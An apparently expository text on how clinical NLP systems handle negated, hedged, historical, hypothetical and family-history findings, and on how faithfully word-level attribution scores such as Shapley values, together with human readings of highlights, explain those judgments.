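Doctors record some findings as possible, past, hypothetical or belonging to a relative, rather than simply present or absent. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) gives the example of a note that begins "patient denies chest pain, sister had MI at 45". The chest pain is absent, and the MI (heart attack) was the sister's. The note also includes a plan for a statin "if lipids remain elevated". The treatment is hypothetical, but "remain" implies that the patient's lipids are already high. Cues like "possible", "history of" and "if" change a finding's status without negating it as "no" does. They are harder than negation for programs to handle, and one number per word shows their effect poorly.

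### ConText

NegEx gives each finding one label, absent or not absent. ConText, its extension, gives each finding three:

| Label | Default | Alternatives | Typical cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | affirmed | negated | "no", "denies", "without" |
| Time | recent | historical | "history", "previous" |
| | | hypothetical | "if", "return", "as needed" |
| Experiencer | patient | someone else | "mother", "father", "aunt" |

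Chapman and colleagues built it to help detect outbreaks from emergency-department reports, where a new cough matters more than an old one. They therefore defined "historical" as having begun at least 14 days before the visit. A condition that is historical in this sense can still be making the patient ill.

The program changes a default only if the finding falls within the scope of a relevant cue. It skips phrases that only resemble cues, such as "poor history" and "social history", just as NegEx skips pseudo-negations. Most scopes extend to the end of the sentence unless a termination term comes first, whereas NegEx uses a five-word window. "But" ends the scope of a negation, and "presenting" ends the scope of a reference to the past. In "History of COPD, presenting with shortness of breath", the COPD (a chronic lung disease) is historical and the shortness of breath is recent. A few cues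 have different scopes. "Previous" affects only the next term, and the heading "Past Medical History" affects the whole section below it.

These rules give the right labels for the X-ray line, including a historical one for the asthma.

Chapman and colleagues tested the program on 90 emergency reports in which a physician had labelled 1,620 findings.

| Status | Findings | Share that ConText caught | Share of its labels that were right |
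|---|---|---|---|
| Negated | 773 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Hypothetical | 40 | 82.5% | 94.3% |
| Historical | 95 | 67.4% | 74.2% |
| Someone else's | 8 | 50.0% | 100% |

The negation figures are much better than NegEx's original ones, partly because ConText looked for only 55 conditions and another program had already handled words like "afebrile". ConText's clearest weakness is with past findings, since eight findings about other people are too few to draw conclusions from.

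Much of the difficulty comes from the word "history", which can refer to years, as in "history of COPD", or to a few days, as in "No history of nasal congestion". Some past findings have no cue, such as the pain in "When he sits up in bed, he develops pain in the chest", which the physician labelled as historical. Times of day can also cause errors, as when the program labelled chest pressure as historical because the patient had "awoken at approximately 2:45" with it. Even the physician was less sure about time than about negation, and changed 35 of his time labels but only 4 of his negation labels after comparing them with a program's.

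Mowery, Harkema and colleagues (2009), in *Distinguishing Historical from Current Problems in Clinical Reports*, looked for better clues in 42 reports of six kinds. Most of the 854 findings had neither a time expression nor a cue. Three programs that learned rules from hand-labelled features did better than ConText, but ConText had to find its own features. Two of the three learned that a finding under "Past Medical History", "Allergies" or "Social History" is probably historical. The only simple rule for past findings that all three learned was that "no change" signals a past finding. Lists like NegEx's include such phrases only so that the program ignores them, but "no change" also shows that the finding isn't new.

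### Results on other records

ConText recognises hypothetical findings well in some records and poorly in others. Afzal, Pons and colleagues (2014), in *ContextD*, quote F1 scores from a 2009 evaluation of the program on English discharge summaries: 0.96 for hypothetical findings, 0.86 for negated ones and 0.73 for historical ones. They adapted the program to Dutch and tested it on four kinds of record. It scored between 0.87 and 0.93 for negated findings, but between 0.26 and 0.54 for historical ones. It recognised none of the 17 hypothetical findings in family doctors' notes.

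Part of the problem was that the two Dutch annotators often disagreed about historical and hypothetical findings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.56 to 0.63 for historical findings and 0.46 to 0.57 for hypothetical ones, compared with 0.90 to 0.94 for negated ones. When a doctor had considered appendicitis or diverticulitis as a diagnosis, one annotator labeled both hypothetical. The other labeled them recent, reasoning that if the patient had either disease, it was present at the time. Both readings are sensible, but a program that follows one will be wrong under the other.

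The Dutch scores of 0.99 to 1.00 for identifying whose finding it was mean very little, because at least 98% of the findings belonged to the patient. Afzal and colleagues measured how well the program recognised those findings, and a program that answered "patient" every time would also score about 0.99.

### The six classes of the 2010 i2b2 challenge

The 2010 i2b2 challenge was a competition to classify medical problems in hospital notes. The organisers supplied the problems, and each team's program had to assign each one a single class. The class "possible" covers problems that are in doubt, and "hypothetical" covers problems that might arise, as in "Call for any fever". "Conditional" covers problems that occur only in certain circumstances, such as during exercise or after taking a drug.

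In *Improving Classification of Medical Assertions in Clinical Notes*, Kim, Riloff and Meystre (2011) report the winning entry's scores and those of their own system, which they improved after the competition. *Determining Assertion Status for Medical Problems in Clinical Records*, by Clark, Aberdeen and colleagues, describes an entry from MITRE, an American research organisation. The table gives F1 scores on the 18,550 test problems.

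| Class | Share of problems | Winning entry | MITRE | Kim and colleagues, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 70.2% | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Absent | 19.5% | 94.2% | 93.7% | 95.5% |
| Possible | 4.8% | 64.3% | 63.0% | 64.2% |
| Hypothetical | 3.9% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Conditional | 0.9% | 26.3% | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Someone else's | 0.8% | 82.4% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| Overall | – | 93.6% | 93.4% | 94.2% |

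The weak classes have little effect on the overall scores because nine in ten problems are simply present or absent. The systems did well on the rarest class, problems that belong to someone other than the patient, so rarity doesn't explain the weak classes. Clark and colleagues attribute the success on this class to document headings. Of the 113 such problems that their system labelled correctly, 104 were under "Family History". Elsewhere it often failed. For example, it attributed the rash in "Her brother had developed the typical rash" to the patient. A faithful explanation of the successes might therefore have to highlight a heading several lines away from the disease.

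No such heading marks a doubtful finding. The MITRE system labelled 383 of the 883 possible problems (43%) as present, as if the doctor had expressed no doubt. It confused a possible problem with an absent one only 19 times.

The low scores for conditional problems are partly due to inconsistent labelling. Under the annotation rules, allergic reactions count as conditional. The annotators followed this rule for "The patient is allergic to sulfa" but labelled another patient's penicillin allergy as present.

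Giving each problem only one class also loses information. In "no bleeds or strokes in other family members", the strokes are both absent and someone else's. Under the challenge's rules they are labelled only as someone else's, whereas ConText can record both. The challenge also has no class for past problems. Its guidelines class "his dyspnea resolved" (dyspnea is shortness of breath) as absent, so a patient who has recovered gets the same label as one who never had the problem.

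### Marking the scope of doubt

BioScope also marks words that express doubt (*hedges*) and their scopes, under much the same rules as for negation. The position of the cue strongly affects its scope. In a line about a baby "who had possible pyelonephritis with elevated fever", the scope of "possible" covers the kidney infection but not the fever. In "Atelectasis in the right mid zone is, however, possible", it covers the whole sentence, including the collapsed lung tissue mentioned at the start.

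Hedges come in more forms than denials. Vincze and colleagues count "or" as a hedge in "fever, cough or itches", because the reader can't tell which symptom the patient will have. They also count "raises the question of" as a single cue. "Cannot be excluded" contains two negative ideas, but the linguists marked it as doubt rather than negation. Doctors often combine several hedges, as when they write that lung markings "may indicate early reactive airways disease". In BioScope, "may" and "indicate" are separate cues, with one scope inside the other.

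*The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition to detect hedges and their scopes. The competition aimed to help programs separate facts from statements that a writer couldn't back up. According to the University of Szeged's *CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* page, 22 teams submitted results for detecting hedged sentences in biology papers, but only 13 did so for the second task, finding the scopes.

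Programs have continued to do worse on hedges than on negation. In *Negation and uncertainty detection in clinical texts written in Spanish*, Solarte Pabón, Montenegro and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to find both kinds of scope, and reached F1 scores of 92% for negation and 80% for hedges. They also cite an earlier system for English with scores of 91% and 72%, and one for French with 90% and 86%. The gap ranges from 4 points in French to 19 in English.

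### Why a signed score fits doubt badly

A word score can be positive or negative, and doubt is neither. The toy model for negation can be adapted to show the problem. Let p be 1 if the text contains "pneumonia", and let h be 1 if it contains "possible". A model that treats "possible" as halving the probability is

f = p(1 − h/2)

The model outputs 1 for "pneumonia" and 1/2 for "possible pneumonia". If "pneumonia" is added first, it raises the output by 1, and "possible" then lowers it by 1/2. If "possible" is added first, it leaves the output unchanged, and "pneumonia" then raises it by 1/2. The Shapley values are the averages over these two orders, +3/4 for "pneumonia" and −1/4 for "possible".

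Suppose a faulty model gives "no" only half its proper effect, so that it outputs 1/2 for "no pneumonia". Its formula is p(1 − n/2), and its scores are also +3/4 and −1/4. The display would therefore show this error in the same colours as a correct output for a hedged finding.

Someone who knew the toy model could spot the mishandled denial, because "no" should score −1/2. The correct score for "possible" depends on the probability the radiologist has in mind. An accurate model gives the word −0.4 if the radiologist means a 20% chance of pneumonia, and −0.1 if the radiologist means an 80% chance. A tester who sees −0.25 therefore has to find out what the radiologist meant before calling the score wrong.

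The output of 1/2 is also ambiguous. It may represent doubt expressed in the report, or the model's uncertainty about whether the report affirms or denies the disease. Separate outputs for pneumonia being reported as present, absent or possible would distinguish these cases, and the cue would then get a score for each output.

| Text and model | Cue's score for "present" | For "absent" | For "possible" |
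|---|---|---|---|
| "possible pneumonia", read correctly | −1/2 | 0 | +1/2 |
| "no pneumonia", read correctly | −1/2 | +1/2 | 0 |
| "no pneumonia", half-registered | −1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |

In the first column alone, "possible" would look exactly like "no". All three columns together show each cue's effect, but they require three coloured displays instead of one.

Several hedges in one sentence cause a different problem: the more hedges a doctor uses, the less important each one looks. Suppose a report says that the markings "may indicate" pneumonia, and either word alone halves the model's output, with no further drop when both are present. The Shapley values are +2/3 for "pneumonia" and −1/12 for each hedge, a third of what a single "possible" gets. Leave-one-out gives both hedges 0.

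The scores for "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" look even stranger. Suppose a model outputs 0 for "pneumonia excluded" and 1/2 for the full phrase, and "cannot be" has no effect when "excluded" is missing. "Pneumonia" then gets +2/3, "excluded" gets −1/3 and "cannot be" gets +1/6. The positive score for "cannot be" is correct here, even though the phrase is negative, because it restores some of the probability that "excluded" removed.

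### "History of" depends on the question

With cues of time, the same correct model can need very different scores for the same text. Let t be 1 if the text contains "history of", and suppose that the patient's pneumonia is over. If the output is "has pneumonia now", a correct model is

f = p(1 − t)

This is the same as the toy model for negation except that one variable has a different letter, so "history of" gets −1/2, as "no" does. If the output is "has ever had pneumonia", a correct model is f = p. "Pneumonia" then gets +1 and "history of" gets 0, because a past pneumonia counts as much as a current one.

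Both sets of scores are faithful. A display that shows "history of" in blue is no more accurate than one that leaves it grey, unless the reader knows which question the model was answering. Other cues follow other patterns:

| Text | Cue's score for "has it now" | Cue's score for "has ever had it" |
|---|---|---|
| "no pneumonia" | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| "mother had pneumonia" | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| "history of pneumonia", now over | −1/2 | 0 |
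| "history of asthma", still active | 0 | 0 |

The table assumes that neither a denial nor a relative's illness is evidence that the patient has ever had the disease. In the first column, a denial, a relative's disease and a past disease all look the same. The second column separates the past disease from the other two, but telling a denial from a relative's disease would require another output, such as "someone in the family has had it".

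The last row is the hardest to interpret when testing explanations. Asthma often lasts for life, so a doctor who writes "history of asthma" may well mean that the patient still has it. A model that accounts for this should hardly react to "history of", but a model that ignored all time cues would give the same score. Only a comparison with a disease that usually ends, such as pneumonia, could distinguish the two models.

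### How newer systems handle these statuses

ClinicalBench contains 400 questions about 43 patients in MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital records. The questions fall into nine categories, including negation, uncertainty, conditional findings, family history and current state. Stinard used them to test EpiKG, a system that extracts findings from notes and assigns each finding one of seven statuses: the six from the i2b2 challenge, plus one for the patient's own past. EpiKG stores the findings in a graph and can select them by question type, such as by leaving out past conditions when the question is about the present.

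The main tests used Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer Anthropic's latest model.

| What the model received with the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% |
| Passages found by a search | 52.0% |
| Passages and findings, without statuses | 50.0% |
| Passages and findings, with statuses | 46.2% |
| Passages and findings with statuses, selected by type of question | 60.2% |
| All the patient's notes | 59.2% |

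Adding the statuses didn't help overall, and the small drop could be due to chance. It seemed to help with negation (up 22.7 percentage points) and uncertainty (up 15), but accuracy fell by 30 points on questions about the past and by 45 on questions about the order of events. These figures are rough because each category had only 20 to 30 questions. The pattern makes sense, though, because a status of "present" from an old admission can be out of date. Stinard shows a case in which the system retrieved gallstones as present although a later admission suggested they had gone.

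Giving Opus 4.6 all the notes worked almost as well overall as selecting findings by type of question, but this approach scored only 18% on questions about a patient's current state. EpiKG scored 70% on these when the researcher supplied each question's category in advance. This suggests Opus 4.6 had trouble identifying which of many recorded conditions still applied, but the scoring makes it hard to be sure.

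A program scored the answers by looking for keywords. For questions about uncertainty, family history, conditional findings, current state and the past, it didn't check whether the answer affirmed or denied anything. An answer that called a possible pneumonia definite could therefore count as correct. The program agreed with a physician only 54% of the time, so the benchmark can't show how well language models understand hedges.

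The physicians' ratings are better evidence. Two outside physicians compared answers to 50 questions. They agreed that the answer was fully correct for 24% of the questions when the model had no records and 46% when it used EpiKG. That gain is smaller than the keyword scores suggest, and it mostly shows that access to the patient's records helps. One of the physicians, a resident, saw almost no difference (64% against 66%). Stinard designed the system and the benchmark and founded a company that may use the technology, so a test by other researchers would be valuable.

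The most useful result is that 56% of the reference answers were defective in the 120 questions Stinard reviewed. The outside physicians found defects in 61% to 64%. A program had generated most of the answer key, and Stinard traces the problem to its systematic misreading of "history of CHF". The program took the phrase to mean that the heart failure had resolved, but doctors use it for a chronic disease. Eight other reference answers attributed a relative's disease to the patient.

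Someone who used such a key to test explanations would expect "history of" to have a strong negative score for "has heart failure now". They would then fault a model that correctly gave the phrase a score near zero, and approve of one that made the same mistake as the key. Automatic labels for past findings are evidently not reliable enough to serve as a standard, although labels for denied findings are.

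Expert labels are better, but they also become less consistent with more statuses to choose from. In *A natural language processing pipeline for identifying pediatric long COVID symptoms* (2025), eight experts reviewed 4,586 findings that a program had extracted from clinical notes. Their agreement was 0.96 out of 1 on findings where they had chosen only between present and absent, but 0.623 across all five statuses.

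The long-COVID researchers tried to avoid the problem by dropping every finding with any other status. This raised accuracy but removed 2,090 findings, about half the total. The experts had marked 829 of those as present, so the program must have given them the wrong status. A test of explanations that kept only the clear cases would also lose many real symptoms.

### Testing explanations on doubt and time

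Murdoch and colleagues scored the Yelp phrase "used to be my favorite", which contains a time cue. But this example doesn't show how a method would treat "history of heart failure", where the patient may still have the condition.

A clinical test could avoid setting a correct score for each cue. A researcher would choose notes on which physicians agree, then ask the model whether the patient has a finding now, whether the patient has ever had it, and whether the writer expressed doubt about it. Deleting the cue would show which answers depend on it. For a past pneumonia, deleting "history of" should change the first answer but not the second. For chronic heart failure, it should change neither. Deleting "possible" should change the answer about doubt.

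The researcher could then check whether the word scores change from question to question in the same way. If the effect of "history of" on the model's answers varies between questions but the method always gives the phrase the same score, the fault is in the method. The researcher would have to delete cues that repeat each other, like "may" and "indicate" in "may indicate", together, since removing only one might not change the answer.

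## What a reader can conclude from highlighted words

A doctor sees word scores only as colours on a page. Even when a score is faithful, the doctor may misjudge the colour or draw a conclusion that the score doesn't support.

### How people read highlights

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from English reviews. The words were in different shades of red, which supposedly marked how much each had mattered to a model that judged the review's sentiment. The workers rated the importance of one word in each sentence to the model, from 1 to 7. The shades were actually random, so any pattern in the ratings beyond the effect of the colour had to come from the workers.

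Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, but they also rose with a word's length up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word fills a larger coloured box. Strongly positive or negative words also got higher ratings, which suggests that people confused what influenced the model with what would have influenced them. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important.

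A second study with 25 German speakers and a third with 60 people and real integrated gradients scores also found that word length affected how important a word looked. "Pneumonia" has nine letters and "no" has two, so "pneumonia" would probably look more important in the same shade. Bar charts drawn apart from the text removed the length effect, but not most of the other effects.

Neighbouring words can also affect a rating. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran a similar test on Wikipedia sentences, with 64 readers for random scores and 36 for SHAP values. With random scores, a strong colour on "New" could make a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A strongly coloured neighbour from outside the phrase made the word seem less important. With SHAP values, only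 right-hand neighbours in the same phrase had a significant effect, and its direction depended on the rated word's own colour. Neighbours affected ratings in both experiments, but in different ways, and Jacovi and colleagues present their result only as proof that such effects exist.

Neither study examined negation specifically. Schuff and colleagues also used only one colour, so their results don't show how people read a blue "No" beside a red "pneumonia". An easy way to test this would be to show people the display and ask what the model had predicted.

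Clinicians may read highlights differently from online workers, but the evidence is mostly about which explanations they prefer. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians, most of them nurses, about a model that predicts from an admission note whether a patient will die in hospital. Fifteen preferred reasons written by a large language model, and twelve preferred LIME highlights. Nobody's first choice was highlights based on attention weights, and several people complained that this method coloured words like "of" and "with".

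The written reasons came from a separate language model, which saw the note and the prediction but not how the first model had reached it, so they were plausible but not necessarily faithful. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a large study that included clinical experts, found that written explanations led to severe overreliance, though they could help when combined with visual ones. Its visual explanations were saliency maps rather than highlighted words, but clinicians' preferences still seem a poor guide to which explanation is safest.

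Highlighting whole sentences would at least keep "no" with the disease it negates. One clinical expert quoted in *CHiRPE* (2026) asked for selected sentences alongside a graph. But sentences can be highlighted for different reasons. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians saw highlights that a language model had chosen for their relevance to the question, regardless of which answer it had recommended. Such highlights help people find a passage but don't explain the recommendation.

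### Ratings in medical coding and drug safety

The best-known physician ratings of text explanations come from medical coding, in which hospitals assign standard codes to patients' diagnoses and procedures. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) introduced CAML, which predicts codes from discharge summaries and uses attention to pick out the four-word passage that mattered most for each code. For each of 100 predicted codes, one physician read passages from four methods, with five words of context on either side, and marked those that adequately explained the code.

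| Source of the passage | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Similarity to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Matching the note to the code's description did about as well as CAML, though it had a slight advantage because Mullenbach and colleagues left out cases where it found no match. This method ignores the model's calculations, so the ratings measure plausibility and provide little evidence about whether CAML used the words it highlighted.

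Mullenbach and colleagues don't report checking whether any of the passages denied the disease. A physician would presumably reject an obvious denial, but the format could make one hard to see. In a long list of denied symptoms, the "no" may be more than five words before the passage. The program also deleted every token without a letter, so the shorthand "(–) Metastasis" would have become plain "metastasis". Deleting punctuation also obscures where a negation's scope ends, as in one passage offered for heart failure: "no mitral valve prolapse moderate to severe mitral regurgitation is seen".

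An explanation can even become more plausible while losing the ability to represent negation. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) trained simple linear models to imitate a version of CAML, and used a classifier in place of a physician to judge the explanations. The classifier accepted 65 of 99 explanations from the linear models, compared with 48 from the original. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.79 with the original's. But the linear models give each word a fixed weight and ignore word order, so "pneumonia" counts the same in "no pneumonia" as in "severe pneumonia".

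In *Explainability for NLP in Pharmacovigilance*, Dürlich, Bergman and colleagues (2025) trained four models to sort reports of suspected side effects by seriousness, a task the Swedish Medical Products Agency has to do. They explained the models with integrated gradients and with expected gradients, a variant that uses other reports as the baseline. For all four models, terms that the agency's assessors already search for, such as those for epilepsy and hallucinations, scored higher than other words.

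This is mildly reassuring, but it isn't evidence about negation. Dürlich and colleagues combined each word's scores across 2,997 reports, and in their main analyses they didn't separate symptoms recorded as present from those recorded as absent. They acknowledge that the scores don't show how words interact.

In one of their results, the phrase "reaction not treated", which comes from the agency's reporting form, mostly counted towards "not serious". A model could reasonably use this as evidence, since people often leave mild reactions untreated. But it may only have learned that the phrase is typical of reports from consumers, which contain most of these form phrases. The agency could test this with a minimal pair, since the form also produces the phrase "reaction treated".

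### What a word score supports

Suppose a display colours "pneumonia" red in "No evidence of pneumonia, but effusion persists", and red means that a word raised the model's probability of pneumonia. A reader can conclude that the word made a positive contribution, as the method defines it, compared with the stated baseline. If the method is complete, all the scores add up to the change in output from that baseline. The word is also a good candidate for further tests.

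Several other conclusions are tempting but don't follow:

| Tempting conclusion | Why it doesn't follow | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has pneumonia | The score describes the model, not the patient | Reading the sentence |
| The model predicted pneumonia | Negative scores elsewhere may cancel the red | Looking at the model's output |
| The model ignored "No" | A model that handles negation perfectly can give "pneumonia" a positive score | Deleting "No" and comparing outputs |
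| Removing "pneumonia" would lower the probability | Shapley values average over many shorter texts, so the effect in the full text may differ | Removing or replacing the word |
| A blue "No" means that the model applied it to pneumonia | "No" might lower the probability of every disease | Swapping "pneumonia" and "effusion" |
| "Pneumonia" raises the probability in other reports too | Its effect depends on the words around it | Testing those reports |

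Most of these checks run the model again on a changed text, which the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't rule out.

### Alternatives and their costs

One alternative gives each word two scores. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, point out that an "important" word can be one whose removal would change the prediction, or one that would produce the prediction almost regardless of the other words. They define

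necessity = the probability that the prediction changes when the word is replaced

sufficiency = the probability that adding the word to a similar text with a different prediction produces the original prediction

One example is a hate-speech detector given the sentence "I hate women". For a good detector, "women" should be fairly necessary for the hate-speech label, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. But the word shouldn't be sufficient for that label, because merely mentioning women isn't hateful.

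The distinction between necessary and sufficient words helps with negation. Suppose a model should output 1 when a report denies pneumonia. A correct model requires both "no" and "pneumonia", while a faulty one outputs 1 if either word appears. For the text "no pneumonia", each word has a Shapley value of +1/2 in both models. But each word is necessary and not sufficient in the correct model, and sufficient but not necessary in the faulty one.

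A necessity score and a sufficiency score for each word still don't show which negation cue goes with which finding. For example, one model might flag any report that denies a fever or a cough. Given the text "no fever, denies cough", a second model that wrongly paired "no" with "cough" and "denies" with "fever" would get the same scores when words are deleted, because the two models differ only in how they pair the words.

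The method also needs many model runs and a second language model to write the replacements. Balkır and colleagues first tried BERT, but it tended to fill gaps with very common words, and they cite evidence that it predicts the original word about half the time. In "___ evidence of pneumonia", it might well put "no" back, which would make "no" look unimportant. They therefore trained their replacement model only on text from the opposite class, which for a report denying a disease would mean reports that don't deny it.

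Direct tests on minimal pairs take less work and are easier to interpret, but each pair tests only what its author thought of. Balkır and colleagues similarly say that counterfactual examples aimed at phenomena like negation may not cover the range of similar texts well.

A third option is to replace the colours with a list of findings, each with its status and supporting text, such as "pneumonia: absent, from 'No evidence of'". A doctor can check this list quickly, and it shows which cue goes with which finding. But a language model can write a correct list and then make a diagnosis that doesn't depend on it. Developers can prevent this by basing the diagnosis on the list alone, but then the diagnosis can't use any information that the list leaves out.

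A *concept bottleneck model* does this with a list of scores for readable concepts, such as fever or pneumonia. In *SHIFAMIND*, Sved and Lu (2026) tested one on 50 common diagnosis codes, using discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. Its average F1 score was 0.164, compared with 0.711 for the best existing system they tested. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and another design might narrow the gap.

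ShifaMind reached 0.712 by separating the diagnosis from the concept scores that clinicians see. One part of the network summarizes the note using 160 queries, each starting from a named concept, and bases the diagnosis on that summary. Another part produces the concept scores, which are between 0 and 1.

Sved and Lu trained the displayed scores on labels from a version of NegEx, which marks a concept as present only if at least one mention isn't negated. In a sample of 5,000 notes, this rule removed 10.8% of the concepts that simple keyword matching would have marked. The displayed scores can therefore reflect negation, but the diagnosis doesn't use them. For the X-ray line, ShifaMind could display a low score for pneumonia while the rest of the network used the word "pneumonia" as evidence of disease.

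Their tests don't rule this out. When Sved and Lu masked words for the concepts most closely correlated with a diagnosis, the diagnosis's predicted probability fell by 13.4 percentage points on average, compared with 2.0 points for other diagnoses in the same note. But they masked every mention, whether the note asserted the concept or denied it. When they replaced the concept-based summary with an ordinary summary of the note, the F1 score fell only to 0.689, so most of ShifaMind's accuracy evidently doesn't require the concepts. Sved and Lu also caution that the queries may not correspond to the concepts they are named after.

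### A worked audit

The following audit combines published methods (minimal pairs, Shapley values and pair scores). The numbers are invented. It starts with a sentence whose labels are reliable: "No evidence of pneumonia, but effusion persists." Each model tested gives a separate probability for each finding.

The tester first deletes the cue "No". The tester then moves the cue's scope, once by swapping the findings and once by joining them with "or".

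| Text | Correct answer | Model A: pneumonia, effusion | Model B: pneumonia, effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence of pneumonia, but effusion persists | absent, present | 3%, 95% | 3%, 20% |
| Evidence of pneumonia, but effusion persists | present, present | 95%, 95% | 95%, 95% |
| No evidence of effusion, but pneumonia persists | present, absent | 95%, 3% | 20%, 3% |
| No evidence of pneumonia or effusion | absent, absent | 3%, 3% | 3%, 3% |

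Model A is right every time. Model B responds to "No", but it also gives a low probability to the finding after "but". The tester knows about this fault in the model before computing any word scores.

Model B may be giving "No" too wide a scope, or it may be treating any "No" as a sign of health. To find out which, the tester could try "No fracture. Effusion persists." If the model still assigns effusion a low probability, it probably reacts to "No" wherever it appears.

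The tester next computes scores for "No" and each finding. Deleting a finding would break the sentence, so the tester replaces it with "fracture". Suppose both models then give the replaced finding a probability of 2%, with or without "No". With the rest of the sentence fixed, these outputs determine the Shapley values and the pair score.

| Model and output | Probability | Score of "No" | Score of the finding | Pair score |
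|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, pneumonia | 3% | −0.46 | +0.47 | −0.92 |
| Model A, effusion | 95% | 0 | +0.93 | 0 |
| Model B, pneumonia | 3% | −0.46 | +0.47 | −0.92 |
| Model B, effusion | 20% | −0.38 | +0.56 | −0.75 |

Model A correctly gives pneumonia a probability of 3%, but the word "pneumonia" scores +0.47 and would appear in strong red. The Shapley values are exact, so if the red misleads a reader, the problem is the highlighting format. It omits the pair scores, which show that "no" cancels almost all of the effect of "pneumonia" and does not change the effect of "effusion".

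In Model B, "No" scores −0.38 for effusion, where it should have no effect. The score is faithful because "No" lowers the model's probability of effusion. Showing "No" in grey would only hide the model's mistake.

The method would be at fault if a program estimated the Shapley values from too few samples and gave "No" a score of −0.05 for pneumonia in Model A, when the model's outputs imply −0.46. A gradient near zero is harder to judge because it may correctly describe the effect of a tiny change in the input. It is misleading if the display presents it as the effect of having "No" in the sentence.

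Sundararajan and colleagues couldn't find an experiment that separated faults of the model from faults of the method. The audit makes them easier to separate by using readable sentences with known answers, and it takes only eight or nine runs per model. One sentence isn't enough, so the tester should repeat the audit with other findings and with cues like "denies", then try real reports.

### Why word scores are still worth having

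The audit works only if somebody already suspects a problem with negation. Word scores can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, as they did in the Swedish study.

Dürlich and colleagues wanted to know why their models misclassified some reports. They first asked an assessor to relabel the 345 reports that two of the models had both got wrong, and more than half of the labels changed. Then they compared the word scores of correctly and incorrectly classified reports. Few of the individual words they had singled out showed a clear pattern, but phrases from the reporting form and references to time often counted towards "not serious".

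Most of the form phrases came almost entirely from consumers, so Dürlich and colleagues tested the models separately on reports from consumers and healthcare workers. In all four models, recall (the share of serious reports that the model caught) was more than 20% lower for consumers. The gap remained after they corrected the labels. This doesn't prove that the form phrases caused the gap, but removing them and running the models again would be a simple test.

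One score per word is better suited to revealing that a model relies on an irrelevant word than to showing how it handles negation. A heading on a form should have almost no effect on how serious a side effect seems, so a consistently large score, positive or negative, is suspicious even if the reader doesn't know which other words the heading interacts with. A score for "no" is harder to judge because the word's proper effect depends on the finding it applies to and the question the model is answering.

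This also means analysts shouldn't dismiss "no" as one more irrelevant word, as Miok and colleagues did when they filtered it out of LIME's results for discharge summaries.
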